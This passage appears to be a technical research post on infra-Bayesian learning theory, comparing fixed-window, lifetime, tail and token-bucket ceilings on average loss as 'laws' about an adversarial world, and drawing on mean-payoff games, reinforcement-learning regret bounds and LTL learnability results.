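Chatterjee and colleagues illustrate the failure with a two-state game in which the system has no choices and c = 0.5. The token moves from the first state to the second at a loss of 1. On each later turn, the opponent either keeps it there at a loss of 0.5 or sends it back at a loss of 0. A round trip has an average loss of exactly 0.5, however long the opponent waits, so the long-run average is acceptable. But the window that opens at the start of each round trip stays open until the token returns. If the opponent waits one turn on the first visit, two on the second and so on, no ℓ is large enough.

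The opponent can't win by waiting forever, because only the windows from the last round would stay open and the objective allows a finite number of failures. It has to return and then wait longer the next time, which requires counting. If an opponent with M memory states waits for more than M turns, it must be in the same memory state twice during that wait. It then repeats what it did after the first time, so it never leaves. Its completed waits therefore last at most M turns, and some window length works against it.

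Chatterjee and colleagues proved that the opponent needs unlimited memory in general, whereas the system never needs any. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) describes the same limitation for a player that must keep returning to a costly state but wants its average loss to be 0. If the player returns once every ℓ turns, its average loss is 1/ℓ, which it can make as small as it likes by increasing ℓ. To reach 0, it must let the intervals between visits grow without bound, which a player with finite memory can't do because its behaviour eventually repeats.

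Murphy's memory has no such limit, because its choices can depend on the whole history. An agent that plans for the worst must therefore expect waits to keep growing forever wherever its laws allow it.

### A bound for finite worlds

In the two-state game, a slightly higher ceiling solves the problem. If the opponent is still waiting after m turns, the average loss since the start of the round is 0.5 + 0.5/m. With a ceiling of c = 0.51, the window therefore closes within 50 turns, however long the opponent waits.

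Chatterjee and colleagues proved that in every finite game, if the system has a strategy that guarantees a mean payoff strictly above 0, then it has one for which every window closes within (|S|−1)(|S|W+1) steps. Here |S| is the number of states and W is the largest absolute value of any weight.

The proof starts from the known fact that both players in a mean-payoff game have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state. If the system plays such a strategy, every cycle that the opponent can lead the token around must have a positive total weight, because otherwise the opponent could repeat that cycle forever and bring the mean payoff down to 0 or less. Since the weights are whole numbers, each of these cycles adds at least 1.

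Next, we follow the token through any stretch of (|S|−1)(|S|W+1) steps. Whenever it returns to a state still on the path, we cut out the loop and set it aside. Each loop has at most |S| steps. The remaining path visits no state twice, so it has at most |S|−1 steps and a total weight of at least −(|S|−1)W. The loops contain at least (|S|−1)|S|W steps, so there are at least (|S|−1)W of them. Each loop adds at least 1 to the total, which offsets any negative weight from the remaining path. The total is therefore at least 0, so the window that opened at the start of the stretch has closed.

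With 3 states and weights up to 2, the bound is 2 × 7 = 14 steps. At most 2 of the 14 steps remain after cutting out the loops, and they subtract at most 4 from the total. The other 12 or more steps form at least 4 loops, which together add at least 4.

The size of the margin affects the formula through W. In the two-state game with c = 0.51, multiplying by 100 to get whole numbers gives weights of −49, +1 and +51. The formula gives 103 steps, about twice the 50 that the window needs. With c = 0.501, the largest weights and the wait are both about ten times as large.

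The margin is sufficient but not always necessary. Losses that alternate between 1 and 0 satisfy the fixed-window objective with c = 0.5 and ℓ = 2, without any margin. Chatterjee and colleagues also proved a weaker form of the converse, that if the system can win the bounded-window game, it can keep its long-run average loss at or below c. If it can win with some window length, it can win with length (|S|−1)(|S|W+1).

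In a finite game, the opponent can't gain by making the running average swing forever either. Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, note that the average may have no limit in mean-payoff games, but that choosing between its upper and lower limits makes essentially no difference. When both players follow optimal strategies that depend only on the current state, the token ends up repeating a single cycle.

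Finding out whether any window works can be harder than checking a particular one. For a given ℓ, the algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues takes time proportional to ℓ and polynomial in the size of the game. Deciding whether *some* ℓ works is at least as hard as solving a mean-payoff game, and Dorfman and Zwick call it a major open problem whether those games can be solved in polynomial time. The fastest algorithms they list either take polynomial time only when the weights are small, or make random choices and take subexponential time, which is between polynomial and exponential. For systems that have to keep several kinds of loss down at once, Chatterjee and colleagues proved that no primitive recursive algorithm can decide whether some ℓ works, which rules out any algorithm whose running time is bounded by a tower of exponentials.

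### Chance counts as an opponent

Bad runs can also grow by chance, with nothing keeping count of them. Suppose the world tosses a fair coin every turn, with loss 1 for tails and 0 for heads. This world needs only one state, and its running average goes to 1/2 with probability 1. But a given block of 100 turns has fewer than 35 heads with a probability of about 0.0009, so Matolcsi's law will fail sooner or later. With probability 1, the coin also produces runs of 100 tails, of 1,000 tails and of any other length. A margin between the long-run average and the ceiling therefore isn't enough by itself to make a fixed window work.

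*Stochastic Window Mean-Payoff Games* (Doyen, Gaba and Guha, 2023) explains this with a result about games that contain both an opponent and random events. If the system can meet a window objective with any positive probability, then from some state it could do so even if the opponent decided every random event. The margin therefore has to exist even in the worst case that the world's structure allows. In the coin world, an opponent who controlled the coin would choose tails every time, so the probability of meeting any window objective with a ceiling below 1 is 0.

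Some random worlds do have such a margin. Suppose a machine breaks down at random, but each repair takes at most three turns and the machine then works for at least seven. Even in the worst case, its average loss over a full cycle is 0.3. With c = 0.35, a bad turn has weight −13 and a good turn +7, so a breakdown lowers the total by at most 39 and six good turns make up for it. Every window closes within nine steps. The general formula allows 1,179 steps for ten states because it doesn't take into account how repairs work.

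Doyen and colleagues also found that randomness makes the problem only a little harder. For a fixed window, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the system can win with probability 1, if the window length ℓ isn't too large compared with the game. *Expectation in Stochastic Games with Prefix-independent Objectives* (2024) extended the theory from the probability of success to expected values by reducing the expectation problem to the problem of winning with probability 1.

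More recently, *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* shows how to maximise the expected window average while keeping the average above a minimum on every possible history. The agent first pursues the best expected result, then switches at most once to protecting the minimum. Unlimited memory doesn't improve the result, although it does when the objective is an ordinary long-run average.

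Gaba (2026), in *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*, requires a modest window guarantee on every history and a stricter one with high probability. One example resembles an agent that can stay where it is, with an acceptable loss, or try to reach a better position. Each failed attempt leaves a window of two turns open. To reach the better position with probability 1, the agent must keep trying until it succeeds. But on the one history where every attempt fails, this causes bad windows forever and breaks the modest guarantee.

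If the agent gives up after N failures, the number of bad windows is finite and the guarantee holds. If each attempt succeeds half the time, ten attempts give the agent a 99.9 percent chance of reaching the better position, and allowing more attempts can bring that chance as close to 100 percent as it likes. In models without a worst-case guarantee, an agent that can get arbitrarily close to 100 percent can also reach it. Gaba showed that this is not always true when the agent also needs the guarantee, but that for short fixed windows an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether either is possible.

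For the agent with the stove, a law with a window can be true if the rest of the world has finitely many states and every cycle that Murphy could repeat has an average loss below c. The agent's own actions don't affect those events, so there is no strategy to find. The bound on the window grows roughly with the square of the number of states, which the agent doesn't know, so it can't pick a safe length in advance. It could instead hold a separate law for every window length, just as it holds one for every c. In a finite world with a worst-case margin, some of those laws would be true. If bad runs keep getting longer, every law with a ceiling below 1 is false, even when half of all turns are good.

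## Why not use the agent's own lifespan, or an infinite one?

If bad runs can last longer than any fixed window, one can try a period that no run in the agent's life can exceed. One candidate is the lifespan itself, with a law that the discounted average loss from everything unrelated to the stove is at most c. This law can make learning impossible, though it doesn't always. The other candidate is all of time, with a law that the upper limit of the running average is at most c. This law is harmless, but it gives an agent that plans for the worst nothing to rely on.

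### A law that changes with the agent's patience

Matolcsi rejected using the agent's own lifespan because laws are not allowed to depend on γ. The definition of learnability lets γ rise to give the agent more time to find out which laws hold, but this helps only if the laws stay the same as γ rises. A law that depends on γ changes with it, and can become harder to test as fast as the agent gains time.

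His example is a stove that burns the agent at most 1/(2(1−γ)) times, then turns things to gold. That is at most 50 burns for γ = 0.99 and 5,000 for γ = 0.9999. In the discounted average, the first N turns have a total weight of 1−γ^N. With N = 1/(2(1−γ)), γ^N approaches e^(−1/2), about 0.61, as γ goes to 1. Testing the stove for N turns therefore takes up about 39 percent of the weight of the agent's life, however patient the agent is.

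To calculate the regret, suppose a burn is a loss of 1, staying away from the stove is a loss of 0.5 because the kitchen is cold, and gold reduces the loss to 0 forever.

- If the stove does yield gold, an agent that touches it from the start has a discounted average loss of 0.39. An agent that never touches it loses 0.5, so its regret is about 0.11.
- If the stove only ever burns, the best policy is to stay away and lose 0.5. An agent that completes the test and then gives up loses 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.5, or about 0.70, so its regret is about 0.20.

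Until the last burn, the two stoves behave identically. An agent that runs the test with probability q has a regret of about 0.11(1−q) in the first case and 0.20q in the second. The best compromise is q ≈ 0.35, which gives a regret of about 0.07 in both cases. Starting later or spacing out the burns doesn't help, because the gold then comes later too. No policy can bring both regrets near 0, so the two hypotheses together are not learnable.

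With a fixed limit of 10,000 burns, the problem disappears, because a patient enough agent can run the test using only a small share of the total weight. The test takes up 63 percent of the weight for γ = 0.9999, about 10 percent for γ = 0.99999 and 1 percent for γ = 0.999999.

### Which laws about the lifespan are harmful?

The example proves that laws can't be allowed to mention γ freely, but the agent could still learn some laws that mention it. If the stove's limit were 1/√(1−γ) burns, the test would take 100 turns for γ = 0.9999 and 1,000 turns for γ = 0.999999. Those turns carry about 1 percent and 0.1 percent of the weight, so the agent could learn this law.

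The example also doesn't show whether the average-loss law itself is harmful. The agent again chooses between X and the wasteful action Y, while observations it can't influence add as much as 10 to its loss. If each of its laws caps the discounted average loss from the observations at a different value c, then under each law Murphy can cause a loss of c whatever the agent does, and Y only adds to it. Always playing X therefore has no regret under any of the laws, so the set of laws is learnable.

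With these laws, low regret would also rule out the foolish policy, which it could not do with any fixed-window law. In the world of growing runs, the observations cause a discounted average loss close to 5 when γ is near 1, so a law with c = 5.5 allows Murphy to produce that world. The foolish policy would then lose about 6, while an agent that always plays X never loses more than 5.5 under this law.

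The problem returns when the agent's own actions determine whether it suffers the losses. For example, a law might let burns contribute at most 0.39 to the discounted average loss over the agent's whole life. Murphy can then burn the agent every time it touches the stove until the burns reach that limit, after which the stove is harmless. In the cold kitchen, this law is practically the same as the one about gold and leads to the same regrets.

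So a ceiling on lifetime loss is safe in the weather example but not in the stove example. An agent still learning what its actions affect can't always tell which kind of loss it faces. Kosoy's theorem about communicating laws doesn't establish that laws with lifetime ceilings are learnable, because it covers laws that stay fixed as γ rises. Anyone using lifetime ceilings would have to prove learnability separately for each set of laws.

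### The same obstacle in Markov decision processes

Ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar limit. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how hard an MDP is to explore by its **diameter**. The diameter D is the average number of turns the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that average is largest. An exploring agent may land in a bad part of the world and need up to D turns on average to get out. A world where gold appears only after N burns has a diameter of at least N.

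The UCRL2 algorithm keeps track of all MDPs that are statistically plausible given its observations, and follows the best policy for the most favourable one. It chooses a new MDP and policy once it has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state. With S states, A actions, T turns and diameter D, its total regret is at most 34·D·S·√(A·T·log(T/δ)) with probability at least 1−δ. For a fixed diameter, this grows slightly faster than √T, so the regret per turn goes to 0 as T increases.

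The bound takes a long time to become useful. With 10 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 20 and δ = 0.05, it drops below T, the largest possible regret, only after about 12 billion turns. But a long enough life makes it as tight as one likes.

Now suppose the diameter grows in proportion to the lifespan, say D = T/100, again with 10 states and 10 actions. The bound is then larger than T for every T, so it guarantees nothing. A better algorithm can't solve this, because Jaksch and colleagues also proved that any algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015·√(DSAT) on some MDP with the given S, A and D, provided that T is at least DSA and the other quantities aren't too small. With these numbers, √(DSAT) equals T, so on such an MDP the agent's expected loss is at least 0.015 per turn, however long it lives. *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias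 Function* (2019) lowered the upper bound to the order of √(DSAT), the same order as the lower bound, so no further improvement can remove the diameter.

As with the stove, slower growth is harmless. If D grows like the fourth root of T, for example, UCRL2's regret per turn still goes to 0.

### A ceiling that no finite history can break

An average over all of time uses neither γ nor a time window. With losses on a scale from 0 to 1, the condition "the upper limit of the running average is at most c" is true in the world of growing runs for any c of at least 0.5. It is also a **tail condition**, meaning that no finite beginning of an infinite history can satisfy or break it. Replacing the first n losses changes the running average after m turns by at most n/m, which goes to 0 as m grows, so the upper limit stays the same.

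Such a law gives no useful guarantee to an agent that plans for the worst. Murphy can cause a loss of 1 on each of the first n turns and a loss of 0 on every turn after that. The running average then goes to 0, so this history obeys the law for every c, even c = 0. But the agent's discounted average loss is 1−γ^n, which Murphy can bring arbitrarily close to 1 by choosing a large enough n.

| Length of the bad start | Loss for γ = 0.99 | Loss for γ = 0.999 | Loss for γ = 0.9999 |
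|---|---|---|---|
| 459 turns | 0.990 | 0.368 | 0.045 |
| 4,603 turns | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.369 |
| 46,050 turns | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 |

Each row follows a single history as the agent becomes more patient. The loss falls and becomes negligible for large enough γ. The law looks useful because, in general, the discounted average of a history that obeys it ends up below c plus any fixed margin as γ goes to 1.

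Regret, however, depends on the worst entry in each column. L(π, Λ) is the loss that Murphy can cause for a given γ, so Murphy picks the history after γ is known. When γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, Murphy moves down a row and the loss is 0.990 again. The law guarantees that for every history there is a γ beyond which the loss is acceptable. The agent needs a single γ beyond which the loss is acceptable for every history, and no such γ exists.

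The tail condition therefore has the same worst loss as the law that allows anything. It doesn't reduce the slack in the 010101 world, so low regret still doesn't rule out playing Y forever. The same is true if we replace the upper limit with the lower limit, or require the average to settle at exactly 0.2, because Murphy can always begin to comply later.

The definition of a law supports the same conclusion. Infra-Bayesian laws have to be closed, which means that a law must permit a history if, for every n, it permits some history with the same first n turns. For any history, even one where every turn is bad, and for any n, some history that satisfies the tail condition has the same first n turns. A closed law that permits every history satisfying the tail condition must therefore permit every history.

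### One law for some window, or a law for each

The law "there is some length ℓ for which every block of ℓ turns has an average loss of at most c" has the same defect as a fixed window, even though it doesn't single out any length. Suppose c = 0.5, and Murphy begins with 46,050 bad turns and then causes no further loss. Every block of 92,100 turns has an average loss of at most 0.5, so the history satisfies the law. If the agent is more patient, Murphy can make the bad start longer, and the law will still hold with a longer window.

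A separate law for each length behaves differently, because each law fixes ℓ before γ rises. Under the law with ℓ = 100 and c = 0.5, Murphy does the most damage by alternating 50 bad turns with 50 good ones, starting with the bad. The discounted average loss is then 1/(1+γ^50), which is 0.62 for γ = 0.99, 0.51 for γ = 0.999 and 0.501 for γ = 0.9999. As the agent becomes more patient, this worst-case loss falls toward the law's ceiling of 0.5.

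Having infinitely many such laws isn't a problem in itself. Matolcsi's explanation of the theory includes a proof that a countable set of hypotheses is learnable whenever all its finite subsets are. For a given γ, the agent uses a policy that does well on only the first few hypotheses in a list, and as γ rises, the agent switches to policies that cover more of the list. Its regret goes to 0 on each hypothesis, although regret on later ones may become small only at a much larger γ.

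Separate laws therefore improve on the single law in worlds where some fixed window works, but neither can be true in the world of growing runs.

### Objectives that no finite experience can settle

A related difficulty arises when a long-run condition is the agent's goal rather than its assumption about the world. Engineers often write such goals in *linear temporal logic*, whose formulas combine statements about single turns using words such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually". For example, the goal of swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there is written as "eventually always up".

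In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked which of these goals an agent can learn with a guarantee after finitely many samples. They used the PAC ("probably approximately correct") standard, which requires the algorithm to find, with probability at least 1−δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs may grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. It may also depend on the formula, but on nothing else.

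They proved that a formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is **finitary**, which means that for some fixed H, the first H turns of any history determine whether the history satisfies the formula. "At least 35 of the first 100 turns are good" is finitary, but "Every 100 consecutive turns contain at least 35 good ones" isn't, because a violation could come at any time. So even a fixed-window goal can't have this kind of guarantee if it has to hold forever. A fixed window works better as an assumption about Murphy, because the discount makes violations in the distant future unimportant.

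The proof uses two worlds that are hard to tell apart. In each, the agent starts in a waiting state with two actions. One action leads to a good state with probability p, the other leads to a bad state with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays in the waiting state. The two worlds differ only in which action leads to which state. The goal is to reach the good state eventually. If the agent always takes the right action, it succeeds with probability 1, however small p is, and if it always takes the wrong one, it never succeeds.

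Until the agent has seen one of the rare transitions, it can only guess. After N samples, the probability that it has seen none is at least (1−p)^N. It therefore needs at least log(2δ)/log(1−p) samples. For δ = 0.1, that is 16 samples if p = 0.1, about 1,600 if p = 0.001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, no number of samples is enough for a guarantee.

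Yang and colleagues let the agent return to the start whenever it likes, and their result holds even if the agent can sample any action in any state directly, so the result doesn't depend on the agent getting trapped while learning. To extend it to other formulas, they showed that every formula that isn't finitary has a repeating history for which, however often the pattern has repeated, some continuation would reverse the verdict. They then built the same pair of worlds around that history, so that learning the new formula would require finding the same rare transition. When they ran existing algorithms on the original pair and lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of samples needed for a 90 percent success rate rose steeply.

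The order of choices matters here too. If we fix p first, a long enough trial will reveal the right action. But a PAC guarantee requires us to fix the number of samples first, and p can then be too small for that many samples to reveal it. The definition of learnability for infra-Bayesian agents is more lenient in this respect, because it lets regret fall at a different pace on each hypothesis.

Long-run average loss has the same weakness. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) discusses an example in which one action keeps the agent in a good state for certain, while the other has a probability p of making it leave that state permanently. If every turn outside the good state has loss 1, the second action has a long-run average loss of 1 for any p above 0. With p equal to one in a million and γ = 0.999, its discounted average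 loss is only about 0.001. Choosing the second action by mistake would hardly matter to an agent that minimizes discounted loss, but it would be the worst possible mistake for one that minimizes only the long-run average.

### Scores that the distant future can hardly change

Some goals beyond finitary formulas have finite-sample guarantees. A rule that gives each infinite history a score is **uniformly continuous** if, for every margin ε, there is a number of turns H such that any two histories with the same first H turns have scores within ε of each other. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable, under a version of the standard that doesn't require the number of samples to be polynomial.

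The proof cuts each history off after H turns and scores it as if it continued in some arbitrary fixed way, which changes the score by at most ε. The agent then has a problem that ends after H turns, with each possible beginning of a history as a state. Algorithms for such problems already exist. The number of these states grows exponentially with H, so the proof shows that learning is possible but doesn't give a practical method.

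The discounted average is uniformly continuous, because all the turns after turn H together carry a weight of γ^H. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, H is 459, the length of the first bad start in the table above. The upper limit of the running average is not continuous at all, because two histories can agree for a billion turns and still have upper limits of 0 and 1.

Yang and colleagues also showed that an actual program can learn the objective if it is *computable*, meaning that a procedure can read the history and produce ever closer approximations of the history's score. Computability guarantees continuity and lets the program calculate H from ε. It is not a necessary condition, since they constructed an artificial objective that is learnable but not computable. However, they knew of no similar objective in the literature and suspected that most learnable objectives in use are computable.

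They applied this result to a common workaround, in which researchers replace a temporal-logic formula with a discounted objective that approaches it as the discount factors go to 1. For any fixed factors, the discounted objective is computable and therefore learnable. The original formula is the limit of these objectives and in general isn't learnable. The long-run average isn't learnable either, even though the discounted average is learnable for every γ below 1.

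### What an agent would have to know in advance

The impossibility results assume that the agent knows nothing about the world except the numbers of states and actions. The guarantee can be restored if the agent also knows how quickly the world's long-run behaviour appears. Perez and colleagues express this speed as the **ε-recurrence time**. An agent that follows a fixed rule in a finite world eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. For a given rule, the recurrence time is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1−ε, the agent visits every state in such a group twice within T turns. The recurrence time of an MDP is the largest T over all policies that depend only on the current state.

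Their algorithm needs T as an input. It treats any action that it has tried too rarely as if it led straight to success, computes the best policy under that assumption, follows it for T turns and repeats. This optimism makes it explore actions it has rarely tried, until it has enough data on everything the policy could reach within T turns. With high probability, the number of turns it spends on clearly inferior policies grows no faster than roughly |S|³·|A|·T³/ε⁴, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

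An agent that doesn't know T but knows the smallest positive transition probability can use it to calculate an upper bound on T. The bound can be extremely loose. In one experiment, an agent had to keep visiting two cells of a small grid while avoiding a trap. With 12 states and a smallest probability of 0.2, the formula gives an upper bound of about 22 billion turns, but the actual recurrence time was 19. With the correct value, the algorithm finished in about 40 minutes, and every policy Perez and colleagues saw it return was optimal.

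Prior knowledge of this kind is again a number of turns. Someone who knows that 19 turns almost always reveal the world's long-run behaviour could also have used that to choose a sensible window. An agent that knows little about its world lacks both this knowledge and a sensible window.

The alternative is to give up the deadline and ask only that the agent learn eventually. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) shows that this is possible for every ω-regular goal, meaning any goal that a finite automaton can check on infinite histories. This includes every goal written in linear temporal logic (LTL). The method translates the goal into an average reward, and in general the rewards must depend on a finite memory as well as the current state and action. An algorithm for average reward then converges to an optimal policy, with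 no guarantee about how soon.

In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) developed a version for an agent that lives a single life without restarts. They restrict it to *absolute liveness* goals. If a history satisfies such a goal, it still does after any finite beginning is added. "Eventually always a" is an example. A ceiling on the upper limit of the running average has the same property, but no finite automaton can check it for ceilings between 0 and 1, so their method doesn't apply directly.

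Kazemi and colleagues' agent runs an automaton alongside the world and has a lower loss whenever the automaton registers progress. The world must be communicating, but the automaton may still get stuck. Suppose the goal is "eventually always a, or eventually always not a". The automaton has to follow one of the two options and can't switch to the other. Kazemi and colleagues therefore add an action that resets the automaton but carries a high penalty. If the penalty is high enough, the best policies of the simple kind that their algorithm learns reset the automaton only finitely often and satisfy the goal with probability 1 whenever that is possible.

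The restriction to simple policies, which depend only on the current states of the world and the automaton, is necessary because other policies can have a good long-run average without reaching the goal. Suppose the goal is "eventually always *a*". An agent could stay in *a* for one turn and reset, then stay for two turns and reset, then for three, and so on. The resets become so rare that they don't affect the long-run average, which is as good as that of an agent that stays in *a* forever. But the first agent leaves *a* infinitely often, so it never reaches the goal.

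## Can one bound cover every length of time?

Matolcsi considered two ways to define "on average", a fixed window and the agent's own lifespan, and saw no third. Another possibility is to require that the total loss after any number of turns n be at most cn + K, where c is the ceiling on the long-run average and K is an extra allowance for bad luck. With c = 0.5 and K = 100, the total may reach 600 after 1,000 turns and 500,100 after a million, so the highest allowed average falls from 0.6 to 0.5001.

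This law includes neither a window nor γ. It is broken as soon as the total is too high, whereas no finite history can break a tail condition. With the numbers above, 201 bad turns at the start are enough. Every violation shows up after finitely many turns, so the law is closed, as infra-Bayesian laws have to be.

### From totals to the discounted average

The following calculation is worked out here and doesn't come from a published source. Let S_n be the total loss over the first n turns. The loss on any single turn is the difference between two neighbouring totals, so each S_n enters the discounted sum twice, once with weight γ^(n−1) and once, with a minus sign, with weight γ^n. Collecting these terms (a step called summation by parts) gives

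discounted average = (1−γ)² × (S_1 + γS_2 + γ²S_3 + ...).

Under the law, each S_n is at most cn + K. The sum 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + ... equals 1/(1−γ)², and 1 + γ + γ² + ... equals 1/(1−γ). The discounted average is therefore at most c + K(1−γ) for every γ.

With c = 0.5 and K = 100, Murphy does the most damage by making the first 200 turns bad and then causing a loss of 0.5 per turn. The discounted average is then 1 − γ^200/2.

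| γ | Worst loss under the law | Bound c + K(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.933 | 1.500 |
| 0.999 | 0.591 | 0.600 |
| 0.9999 | 0.510 | 0.510 |

Under the tail condition, Murphy could keep the loss at 0.99 for every γ by lengthening the bad start. Here K caps the length of the bad start and is fixed before γ rises, so the bad start's share of the total weight shrinks as γ rises. The guarantee can still take a long time to become useful. If K is a million, K(1−γ) drops to 0.01 only when the horizon reaches 100 million turns.

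Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) use a closely related bound in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*. They define a policy's *reward averaging time* as the smallest τ such that, from any history and for any T, the policy's expected total over the next T turns is within τ of T times its long-run average. The discounted average is then within τ(1−γ) of the long-run average. Their condition must hold from every history, whereas the cn + K law applies only from the first turn. The difference matters in the world of growing runs (1 bad turn, 2 good, 3 bad and so on), where no finite τ exists because a stretch that starts with a long bad run can exceed the average by any amount.

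### Which worlds obey the law?

An agent can hold a separate law for each pair of c and K, just as it could for each window length, so it doesn't have to guess their values. If the running average of a history stays at or below c after some turn N, the history satisfies the law for c and K = N, because the first N turns can't add up to more than N.

The growing runs break every fixed-window law with a ceiling below 1, but they satisfy many laws that cap the total loss after n turns at cn + K. No K works for c = 0.5, because the total loss exceeds half the number of turns by m/2 after the mth bad run. For c = 0.51, the excess over cn peaks at 3.25 after 325 turns, so K = 3.25 is enough. For c = 0.501, it peaks at about 31.4 after some 31,000 turns. The discounted average approaches 0.5 as γ approaches 1, so the slack approaches 0.01 for c = 0.51 and 0.001 for c = 0.501. Moving c closer to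 0.5 makes this slack as small as one likes, but requires a larger K.

In Matolcsi's example, a bad observation gives a loss of 10 and the wasteful action Y gives a loss of 1. The law with c = 0.51 leaves a slack of 0.1 per turn. An agent with low regret on this law can play Y on at most about a tenth of its turns, weighted by the discount.

The same argument works wherever the running average settles. It is less successful when the average keeps swinging.

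### The price of a swinging average

In the world of doubling runs (1 bad turn, 2 good, 4 bad and so on), the total loss at the end of every bad run is 2n/3 + 1/3. The law therefore holds for c = 2/3 and K = 1/3, but it fails for any c below 2/3, whatever K is.

The discounted average from the first turn is much lower, at 0.499 for γ = 0.99 and 0.501 for γ = 0.999. As γ nears 1, it stays within about 0.003 of 1/2 but never converges. By the summation by parts, the discounted average is a weighted average of all the running averages, with most of the weight on lengths around the horizon. These lengths cover a wide enough range for the high and low running averages to nearly cancel.

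The law allows an average loss of 2/3 and the world causes 1/2, leaving about 1/6 as slack. In Matolcsi's example this slack is about 1.67 per turn, more than the 1 that Y adds. Even so, an agent with low regret might not be able to play Y from the start. Murphy could keep to the doubling runs for a small part of the agent's life, giving up little loss while Y adds its extra loss, and then cause as much loss as the law allows.

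A slightly more cautious foolish policy avoids this. It plays X for the first 1/(2(1−γ)) turns and then, if the observations have followed the doubling runs, plays Y until they deviate. To cause the extra loss, Murphy has to follow the doubling runs for at least half a horizon, and in that time it forgoes more harm than Y can add. The policy's regret therefore goes to 0 under all these laws, even though in the doubling world it plays Y on turns that carry about 61 percent of the total weight.

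### Savings without a limit

The other difficulty is that if few bad things happen for a long time, the gap between cn + K and the actual total grows, and Murphy may use it all up later. In the doubling world with c = 2/3, the gap after 1,023 turns is about 341. The next 1,024 turns are all bad and use up about that much, since each one raises the total by 1 and the bound by only 2/3.

A model that enforces this law has to keep track of the unspent allowance, which can take infinitely many values. Kosoy's theorem that communicating laws are learnable covers only laws with finitely many states, so it doesn't apply.

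This does no harm if the agent's actions don't affect the losses that the law limits. As with the ceilings on lifetime loss, always playing X then has no regret under any of the laws, so the laws are learnable together.

The answer is less clear when the agent's own actions use up the allowance. Suppose the law allows a stove to burn the agent at most cn + K times in the first n turns. An agent that touches the stove from the start gets at most K/(1−c) burns in a row. That number doesn't depend on γ, so a patient agent loses little by running the test. But if the agent first spends n turns away from the stove, the unused allowance lets Murphy burn it about cn/(1−c) times in a row when it returns. With c = 0.5, a test that starts after a million turns can last about another million.

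The loss from a late test therefore grows in proportion to the agent's age, much as the loss from testing Matolcsi's stove grew with its lifespan. Such laws may still be learnable, because an agent may be able to do all its important tests early. A proof of learnability would have to show that the agent never needs many late tests. Whether that is possible in general is unsettled.

### Token buckets

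Applying the bound to every block of turns, wherever it starts, stops Murphy from saving up unused loss allowance for later. This stricter law requires the total loss in any block of w turns to be at most ρw + σ, where ρ is the allowed long-run loss per turn and σ is the most by which a block's loss may exceed ρw.

Network engineers have long used this rule to limit traffic. Jiang (2026), in *On Traffic Characterization in Time-Sensitive Networking and Deterministic Networking*, credits the engineer Rene Cruz with first studying it. *TCP Slice* (2023) describes the **token bucket**, which enforces the rule. Tokens enter a bucket at a constant rate, and each data packet must take one to leave. The bucket holds at most σ tokens and any extra are lost, so the number of packets that leave during any interval is at most σ plus the number of new tokens. More generally, an **arrival curve** is any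 function that limits how much data can arrive in an interval of a given length. *Sub-additive service curves in the Network Calculus analysis* (2026) presents the token bucket as the classic example.

For losses, bad turns correspond to packets. The cn + K law works like a bucket that starts with K tokens and has no capacity limit. Engineers need a limit, because without one a source that had been quiet for long enough could overflow any memory. If the bucket holds at most σ tokens and the link transmits data at a steady rate of at least ρ, the backlog never exceeds σ.

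We can check the stricter law with a finite counter that starts at 0. After each turn, we add the loss, subtract ρ, and reset the counter to 0 if it is negative. The law holds as long as the counter never exceeds σ. If every loss is 0 or 1, ρ = 0.5 and σ = 10, the counter has only 21 possible values. Using a finite counter removes one obstacle to applying Kosoy's theorem, but the theorem also requires the law to be communicating, which isn't guaranteed when Murphy's choices determine how the counter changes.

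Such bounds are also easy to combine. If illness causes harm of at most 0.1 per turn plus 20, and bad weather at most 0.2 per turn plus 5, together they cause at most 0.3 per turn plus 25. If harm can arrive up to Δ turns late, σ rises by ρΔ and the rate ρ stays the same. Jiang lists both rules among the standard results for network traffic.

But the token bucket is closely related to a fixed window. Jiang proves that a limit of N packets in every window of length T implies a token-bucket bound with ρ = N/T and σ = N. The proof covers a longer interval with windows of at most N packets each and counts the last, partly used window in full. Matolcsi's law allows at most 65 bad turns in any 100, so it implies a bound with ρ = 0.65 and σ = 65.

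Conversely, a token bucket keeps the average loss over any w consecutive turns at or below ρ + σ/w, so for any ceiling above ρ, some fixed window is long enough to keep the average under that ceiling. With ρ = 0.5 and σ = 10, every block of 67 turns has an average loss below 0.65.

The growing runs break this law too. A bad run can last at most σ/(1−ρ) turns, which is 185 for ρ = 0.65 and σ = 65. The 187th run, which starts at turn 17,392, is bad and longer than that. Matolcsi's original law failed sooner, by turn 628, but the delay doesn't help here, just as it didn't with longer windows. Limiting Murphy's savings makes the law simpler but also false in the world that motivated the search.

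### A horizon that grows with age

The laws so far don't change how the agent weighs the future. Under a discount factor γ, the agent's horizon is about 1/(1−γ) turns at every age. Hutter proposed changing the weights so that the horizon grows as the agent gets older.

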